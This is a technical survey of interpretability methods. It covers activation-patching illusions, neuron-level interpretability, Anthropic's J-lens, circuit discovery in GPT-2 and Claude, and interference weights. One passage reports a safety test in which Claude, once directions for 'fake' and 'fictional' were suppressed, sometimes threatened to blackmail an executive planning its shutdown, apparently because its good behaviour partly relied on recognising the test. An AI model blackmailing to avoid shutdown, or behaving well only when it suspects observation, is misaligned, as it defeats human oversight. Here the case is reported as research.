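Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger's group, uses gradient descent to find a direction *v* along which patching changes the output in the intended way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed without revealing anything the model normally uses.

A tiny network is enough to show how. For an input *x*, its internal state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is the sum of the second and third entries. The output is therefore always *x*. Nothing reads the first entry. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so the third does all the work. Now take the direction

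$$v=\frac{(1,\,1,\,0)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which ignores the third entry altogether. The experimenter runs the network on *x* = −1 and patches in the value that *v* has on *x* = 1:

1. The states are (−1, 0, −1) in the run being patched and (1, 0, 1) in the other run.
2. Along *v*, these states have the values −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2.
3. Adding √2 times *v* means adding (1, 1, 0), so the patched state is (0, 1, −1).
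4. The output is 1 + (−1) = 0, where before the patch it was −1.

The patch moves the output halfway to its value for *x* = 1 without changing the only entry that carries the signal. In Makelov and colleagues' version, the second entry has twice the weight, so the same patch moves the output all the way to 1.

Patching along the diagonal works because it uses the difference in the first entry to change the second. The first entry differs between the two runs but can't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but is the same in every run. Patching either entry alone leaves the output at −1, and so does copying both in full, which gives (1, 0, −1). No input can produce the patched state (0, 1, −1), which is also true of the states Grant and colleagues studied.

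### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. Some attention heads carry a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the name-mover heads use this signal to pick the other name. An MLP layer lies between the two groups, but earlier work had found it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the signal in that layer's neuron activations, and another in the residual stream just after the layer.

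They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100%, the two names have equal logits. They also counted how often the model's answer changed to the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
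| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part that the name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the tiny network. Removing the part of it that the layer's output matrix maps to zero eliminates most of its effect, and copying the whole layer doesn't help. The residual stream direction passes both checks.

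An MLP layer can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, its output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. A layer with random weights can't have learned to carry the signal, so the successful patch gives no evidence about what the layer does in the normal model.

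### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues at Stanford (2024) objected to the word "illusion". They applied the test to the tiny network's third entry, which everyone agrees carries the signal, using the version of the network in which the second entry counts double. The output matrix in that version ignores some combinations of the second and third entries, so even the third entry has a part that nothing reads. Without that part, a patch along the third entry keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test would wrongly reject the third entry.

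In their calculation, Wu and colleagues shortened the direction when they removed part of it, whereas Makelov and colleagues define their patches for directions of length 1. With the length restored, the third entry keeps its full effect and passes the test. But the misleading diagonal passes too, because the network has only one output and any patch along the direction it reads copies the whole answer. Without restoring the length, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails on this network, but their calculation doesn't show that it fails on a real MLP layer with 768 outputs.

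They also argue more generally that nothing keeps a network's activations out of the directions that later matrices map to zero, so good explanations will often include a component along those directions. They add that the tiny network has no unique set of parts, since its output can be written as *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies the input in more than one way. Makelov and colleagues concede that the hidden layer's axes can be rotated so that the diagonal becomes the working direction, one of the other two axes is never read, and the other is normally inactive. But they reply that in the GPT-2 case, the rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components.

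The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, given that the model gets over 90% of the prompts right. They point out that a patch could halve the logit difference through a trivial change in probability, from 0.505 to 0.5025. Here, though, the average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a 46.7% reduction lowers that to about 6 times. Several components share this task, and Makelov and colleagues argue that three such shifts together would reliably change the answer.

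They mostly agree on the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their direction changed 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, and they also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of the signal. They then trained directions on the attention heads of the same layer. No single head's output was enough to change the answer, and the two most important heads together changed less than 20% of answers. A direction across the whole attention layer's output changed 48%, so an experimenter who tried only single heads would have missed the signal.

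Makelov and colleagues had also found directions that changed a recalled fact in GPT-2 XL. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction came from a single pair of facts, so the search could have learned just to return the other prompt's answer. In the 2024 conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues wrote that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Testing on new prompts therefore helps, but it isn't enough, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 small still had its effect on a test set with new names and sentences. Patching the whole component as well would have shown that the direction was misleading.

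### The return to neurons

Much of this work assumes that neurons are poor units of intervention. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on neurons too early and that the original evidence for superposition was misread. The main example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that nothing downstream uses that combination.

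The essay attributes the messy last layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture. Cammarata found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret in a network with the same size and training data but later design improvements. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had one neuron for cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, the small networks should instead have had neurons that each responded to several unrelated things.

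Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

For language models, the essay gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have large positive or large negative activations, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one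 counts as a single job. This seriously weakens a comparison with the 2023 figure, since both the models and the standard of interpretability have changed.

### How many neurons a model needs

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), has firmer evidence because it includes interventions. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

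Zero ablation is less of a problem here than in earlier experiments, because the activations it replaces are already the closest to zero. But the strong neurons change from token to token, and a neuron that is weak on one may be essential on the next, so the experiment doesn't show that 92% of neurons are dispensable.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only these descriptions, a model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its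 description. This reversed 73% of the repairable damage.

All the sparsity figures came from one model, so a group posting on the forum LessWrong repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit.

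In all four families of dense models (those that aren't mixture-of-experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold, from 14,000 to 286,000. The rise was smaller in the other families, down to 1.4-fold in Granite. A researcher who wants to account for one prediction therefore has more neurons to explain in a larger model.

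inneratom-ai also points out that the Goodfire experiment left one expert untouched, the one that is active on every token. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%. Another concern is that the router might make neurons look more selective than they are. Each expert receives only certain tokens, so its neurons can appear specialised simply because they never see anything else. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method in two other models, neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

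### Objections to the essay

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports several researchers' objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who also signed the reply to Makelov and colleagues, said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much.

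The November paper partly answers Potts's objection, since its ablations and predictions can be checked. It doesn't answer Hilton's, because labeling every neuron still wouldn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce one prediction. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The results could also depend on the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether they would hold for gibberish, patterns a model has to learn within the prompt, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text might behave differently in these cases, which are often the ones safety researchers care about.

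### Directions named by words

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) proposes another kind of unit. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the change to the residual stream that, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to say "spider" later.

The full paper, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the calculation. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it records how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t* would alter the final state at the same position or a later one, *t′*. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts:

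$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying a state by this matrix, rescaling it and applying the usual unembedding gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's readout. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the intermediate state. It works less well in earlier layers because the model represents things differently there.

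The J-lens has one direction for each token, and there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so the directions overlap, as in superposition. Because all the directions together could describate almost any state, the J-space includes only states that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few of them, usually no more than 25. In Anthropic's Claude models, the J-space part of a state accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

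### Swapping one word for another

Anthropic tested the directions by swapping them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the state contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

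Changing "soccer" to "rugby" when the model is about to name a sport is weaker evidence than the spider swap, because the method selects directions for their effect on what the model says. In the spider example, the inserted word, "ant", isn't the answer, and the model has to work out the number of legs from it. The "ant" direction might already contain some "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. The swap of the intermediate word took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than the answer swap, as it should if the model uses that word to compute the answer.

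Over 50 similar questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another experiment, the same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic concludes that all four computations use one shared representation. Swaps worked less often over a wider range of topics, where 76 of 192 succeeded, or 101 at double strength.

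These swaps show that the J-lens directions can change an answer, but other directions might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each intermediate concept from recorded activations, without using the lens. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped the two parts separately. The inside part made up only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values. Most of the outside part's effect therefore came through the J-space.

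The J-lens swap gives better evidence than a trained search does, because nobody optimises the J-lens directions to make a particular swap work, and the word "spider" also appears in the run without an intervention. By contrast, in the diagonal direction that Makelov and colleagues describe, the component that could affect the output was inactive until the patch.

### What the J-space leaves out

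Anthropic also deleted the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words that the intact model was about to output. Claude still wrote fluently, judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. The altered model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

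A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the question was. Swapping it for "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. A direction that the model uses for one task can have no effect on another, so experimenters have to repeat the intervention for each behaviour.

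The method may be useful in safety testing. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, but it never does. The lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. When Anthropic suppressed the directions for these words and related directions, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

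The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. In an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) find several close similarities with the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues also list differences. For example, a transformer has no loops within a single pass, and they found no clearly separate specialist systems. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

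Naming directions after tokens also limits what the lens can find. It misses concepts that need several tokens, though extensions of the method capture some of these. Its readouts are also mostly noise in the first third of the network. Swaps of number words often failed. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that don't match the words for them, and the experiments don't show which.

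## Tracing circuits in small and production models

Swapping "spider" for "ant" shows that a state inside the model affects its answer, but not which components produced that state or which later ones use it. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers also have to work out how the components connect, which they do by combining many interventions into an account of a circuit.

### Patching a single connection

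Patching a head's output changes what every later component receives, so the result combines the effects of all the routes by which the head influences the answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which separates these routes by changing one connection and holding the others fixed.

Suppose head A outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on an altered one. Head B outputs twice what it receives from A, and the logit difference is the sum of the two outputs, which is 3 on the original prompt. Patching A in the usual way lowers the logit difference to 0. Patching only the connection from A to the output lowers it to 2, because B still outputs 2. Patching only the connection from A to B lowers it to 1, because A still adds 1 directly. Two-thirds of A's effect therefore passes through B.

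To patch the connection from a sender to a receiver in a real model, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt, holding every other attention head at its original output. Record what the receiver now gets as input.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after it react. The change in the logit difference measures the importance of the connection.

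The MLP layers can still change in the second step, so a "direct" connection between two heads includes routes through MLPs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method into a way of stating which paths a behaviour depends on.

### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In this task, a prompt might name Mary twice and John once, and the correct next word would be "John". On prompts built from 15 templates, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The altered prompts used for patching had the same templates but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice.

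A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the repeated one and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "Mary" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "Mary", find the first one and pass on its position |
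| Induction | 4 | At the second "Mary", find the token that followed the first one, and also pass on the position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the last token, use this information to steer the name movers away from "Mary" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "John" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers if those are ablated |

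They found these heads by working backwards from the output, first patching the connection from each head to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly supported the right answer, and two in layers 10 and 11 strongly opposed it. To check that the first three copy names, they calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

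Next they asked what makes the name movers attend to "John". A head's attention depends on a query from the current position and keys from the positions it could attend to, and the head then copies values from the positions it selects. An experimenter can patch the queries, keys and values separately. They found the four S-inhibition heads by patching connections to the name movers' queries. Without these heads' normal signal, the name movers attended more to "Mary".

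This signal has two parts, the position of the first "Mary" and the identity of the name. Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts that kept, reversed or randomised each part, and found that a simple sum described the results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

*P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. *T* is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 if the two names are swapped. Position matters more than identity, so the heads mainly pass along the position of the name to avoid.

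Patching connections to the S-inhibition heads' values showed that these heads take input from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching the induction heads' keys showed that they in turn take input from the previous-token heads. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences by raising the score of "B" after "A B … A". Here they supply a position instead, so a head's role on one kind of text can be a poor guide to its role on another.

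Finally, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, an early case of self-repair. When they repeated the first experiment on the damaged model, they found the eight backups. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, but one normally attends more to the repeated name.

The account leaves out the MLP layers. Ablating any one of them except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

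### Three tests of a circuit

To find out how much of the behaviour the 26 heads explain, Wang and colleagues defined three tests. *F(M)* is the full model's average logit difference, and *F(C)* is the average when every head outside the circuit *C* has its mean output from the three-name prompts. *K* is a set of heads to remove, and *v* is a single head:

$$\text{faithfulness gap} = |F(M)-F(C)|$$

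$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

$$\text{minimality of } v = |F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

A good circuit has a small faithfulness gap and small incompleteness for every subset *K* of its heads. A head belongs in the circuit only if it makes a noticeable difference for at least one choice of *K*.

The circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, had a gap of only 0.1 but did poorly on completeness. Removing a whole class of heads damaged the simpler circuit far more than the full model, which has backup heads.

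The 26-head circuit passed that version of the completeness test. It failed when a search picked the most damaging sets of heads, with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits. In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of *K*, though for several heads the change was only slightly larger than that.

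### One circuit, many scores

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They rescored the circuit for Mary and John in several ways. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its score. Resampling gave a lower score than mean ablation, and ablating heads at every token position gave a lower score than ablating them only outside the positions specified in the circuit. Depending on how these methods were combined, the score could be above 100% or below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely.

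The median was well over 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated connections and distinguished token positions. They find this especially worrying because that version best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues describe.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before calculating a percentage or calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the full model, a score of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

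Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider such extremes largely harmless. They tend to occur on prompts where the full model's response is small, so a modest error is a very large percentage of it. That doesn't explain why the typical score changes with the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, because zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, removes the signal that a name comes next.

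### Letting a program find the connections

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates the search for connections. It starts with the full model's graph *G* and prunes a copy *H*:

1. Start at the output and take one incoming connection *e*.
2. Replace the value it carries with the value from an altered prompt.
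3. Measure how much further the predictions move from those of the full model. Delete the connection permanently if the increase in KL divergence is below a threshold τ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H\setminus e)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H)<\tau$$

4. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then move to the next component towards the input.

When either of two components is enough to produce the behavior, ACDC permanently deletes the connection it tests first and keeps the other, so the resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete.

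ACDC worked well on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. It kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these covered all five types of component in the known circuit. On the task with Mary and John, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, because removing them improves that score. It found them when it used KL divergence, but only at very low thresholds. Its results also varied considerably with the settings.

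Edge attribution patching replaces ACDC's separate tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply attribution patching to connections and keep those with the largest estimates. This still takes only three runs for each pair of prompts. ACDC needs a test for every connection, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. (Syed and colleagues call this growth exponential, but the algorithm tests each connection only once.)

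Edge attribution patching can't use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, for the unaltered model, so every gradient there is zero. With other metrics, it matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

The fast method did so even though its estimates were poor. On the third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. A rough ranking may be enough to recover the main connections. But the hand-made circuits are uncertain too, so agreement with them is limited evidence that the method is accurate. Syed and colleagues suggest using the fast method first and then running ACDC on what remains.

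A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the altered prompt and the original. Wu and colleagues improve on this by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. If *a* is the activation, *g* the gradient and *N* the number of steps, the two scores are:

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_N-a_0)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g_k$$

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

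Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 4, and then stays at 1, where the gradient is 0. The true effect is 4. EAP-IG gives 2 because it weights both gradients equally, while CEAP gives 4. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on new samples of prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

A better approximation formula can't remove all of the instability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, and found that these effects varied greatly from prompt to prompt. An average over a limited set of prompts is therefore uncertain even when each effect is exact, and selecting connections by score can turn small differences into very different circuits.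 Méloux et al. recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

### Prompts the circuit has not seen

Researchers usually find and test a circuit on the same kind of prompt. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit for Mary and John on prompts that repeat both names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John was happy. Mary gave the apple to". A circuit that works by crossing out repeated names should fail on these prompts, because no name would be left.

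GPT-2 small still preferred "John", with a logit difference of 2.1, and the circuit alone had a larger difference of 2.7. When the prompt mentioned John a third time, the model's logit difference fell to 1.2 while the circuit's was 3.2, which made the circuit 259% faithful by the usual measure.

Nainani and colleagues attributed this to how the circuit was tested. The test ablates all routes outside the circuit, including every route from the extra "John" to the heads that detect repetition. Those heads could respond only to the second "Mary", so the circuit always steered away from "Mary", which was the correct name to avoid. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the two repeated names.

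They also searched for new circuits on these prompts. Both new circuits contained all the heads of the original circuit, and their connections overlapped with the original's by 92% and 85%. Nainani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuit is surprisingly general. The overlap supports that conclusion for the heads, but the three-step procedure no longer explains how the model gets the answer.

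Other tasks show much less reuse. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in endless ways. They had hoped that models trained with mostly zero weights would be forced to use one circuit, but found no strong evidence that they were.

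Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found more overlap. They created 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs of variants, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the model reads which object is in each box and then names the contents of one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

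Even in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the median overlap was 0.45, far above the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues saw between templates. A difference in methods could explain much of this gap. Rai and colleagues averaged across 600 prompts before choosing the top 5% of connections, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts.

Averaging can also combine unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with simple additions and searched for one circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on one task alone and tested on the other scored −0.17 and 0.12. The combined circuit contained connections from both, but this could not be inferred from its high faithfulness. The researchers propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then searching for one circuit per group.

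Differences between a model's circuits may also indicate how well it generalises. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes measuring how consistently a model uses the same circuit across parts of a task, and reports that asking the model to reason step by step can make its circuits more consistent. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that circuits shared between arithmetic formats predict whether a model generalises across them.

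### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic applied a different method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build a replacement model from interpretable features instead of selecting heads and MLP layers.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes activity with a few active features, but it learns to predict the outputs of the MLP layers from their inputs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 30 million features, according to *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the research.

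The transcoder then takes the place of the MLP layers. For each prompt, the researchers also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original run, and add an error term for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The result matches the original model's output on that prompt. Each feature's input is now a plain sum, so the contribution of a source feature *s* to a target *t* is easy to calculate:

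$$\text{contribution}_{s\to t} = f_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *f* is the source's strength on this prompt and *w* is the weight of the connection. The attribution graph shows the largest contributions along the paths from the prompt to the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The replacement model might have reached the answer differently from Claude, so they tested the explanation on Claude itself. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

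The graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a summary of the paper. Even the successful graphs capture only a fraction of the computation, according to *Paper of the Day*. Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out much of what needs explaining. On the prompt about Mary and John, such a graph could show that information about "John" reaches the output, but not why the name movers attend to "John", which is the main thing the 26-head circuit explains.

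Anthropic's later J-lens swaps, such as the one from "spider" to "ant", extended the Dallas test to newer models. They worked on many two-step questions, which is broader evidence that the models use intermediate answers. In preliminary work from May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour.

### Interference weights

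An attribution graph explains one response to one prompt. A general account would require reading the connections between features directly from the weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that Anthropic's researchers studied single prompts mainly because interference weights are an obstacle to this.

The obstacle comes from superposition. The weight between two features depends on how much the direction that one writes to overlaps with the direction that the other reads from. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, A and B had a dot product of −½, so a component that writes A to the stream also lowers any reading of B, even if the two are unrelated. Interference weights are connections of this kind that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harm it.

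Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear examples of interference weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million "virtual weights" between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. When the model completed "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", other paths outweighed this connection.

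They measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they ablate it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the predictions, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here *a* lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities *p*. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50%, its effectiveness on that prompt is 0.125. A large weight can have almost no effect if it acts on an improbable token. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.001% gives an effectiveness of only about 0.00002.

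Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, and effectiveness couldn't separate them.

The remaining connections were still too many to read. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million connections, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that the description needs better units, since the same model can look dense in one set of units and sparse in another.

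Claude 3.5 Haiku may also contain many interference weights. Anthropic had found that many of the model's virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. But measuring a weight's helpfulness took a lot of compute even in the tiny model, and Turner and colleagues say their measures don't scale well to frontier models.

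## Where a model recalls a fact

In Claude's attribution graph for the Dallas question, features for the city activated features for Texas. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the link must come from the weights. Researchers have looked for such links with causal tracing, a form of activation patching for factual prompts. Causal tracing shows where in the network a fact becomes available during a run, but researchers still have to infer which weights supply it. Much of the disagreement about stored facts concerns that inference.

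### Causal tracing

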